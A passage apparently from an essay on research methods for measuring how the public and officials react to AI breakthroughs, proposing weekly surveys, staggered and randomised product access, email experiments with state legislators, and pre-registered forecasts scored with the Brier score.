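The simplest improvement is a survey that is already running when the breakthrough arrives. It should ask a new random sample the same questions every week, including whether they have used the product, seen someone else's results or only read about it. For a 2-point difference between two samples to exceed the usual margin of error, each sample needs about 4,800 people, far more than a typical national poll includes.

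Staggered access would help separate the effects of use from those of publicity. Suppose a company releases a product in one country three months before releasing it in a similar country, and in those months support for regulation rises by 8 points in the first country and 5 in the second. People in both countries have read the news, so the 3-point difference is an estimate of the effect of access, including the effect of living among other users. The company would have to choose the order at random, or at least not start where it expects the most enthusiasm. Admitting user groups from a waitlist at different times could work the same way, though news and screenshots from the first group would reach the others and make the effect look smaller.

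Randomised access could also separate the effects of capability and interface, which no evidence from 2022 does well. A company could randomly assign new users to the old or the new model, and to a chat window or a new kind of interface. Comparing the four resulting groups would give an estimate of each component's effect and of their interaction. Charging half of each group would also test the effect of free access. To measure viral adoption, researchers could give a product to 10% of staff in some workplaces and 90% in others, then compare the staff without access in the two sets of workplaces. Any difference between them would come from their colleagues' use. These experiments would be irresponsible with a system that has dangerous capabilities, so researchers would have to use controlled demonstrations instead.

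Officials can take part in experiments as well. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* describes one in which researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some only described the organisation. After the next breakthrough, a similar experiment could vary whether the message stresses a new capability, the number of users or a recent accident, and record which offices respond. The replies would show what gets an official's attention, though they would be weak evidence of how the official would vote on a law.

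Registering forecasts before a release would test the four expectations most directly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question which warning shots would matter to which decision-makers. Someone who thinks capability drives the reaction could give an 80% chance that a government will call an emergency meeting within two weeks of a restricted release, while someone who thinks use drives it gives 20%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the meeting takes place, the first forecaster scores 0.04 and the second 0.64, where lower is better. A forecaster could be right about one event by luck, so both should make forecasts for every release above a fixed level of capability, including those that seem unlikely to cause a reaction.
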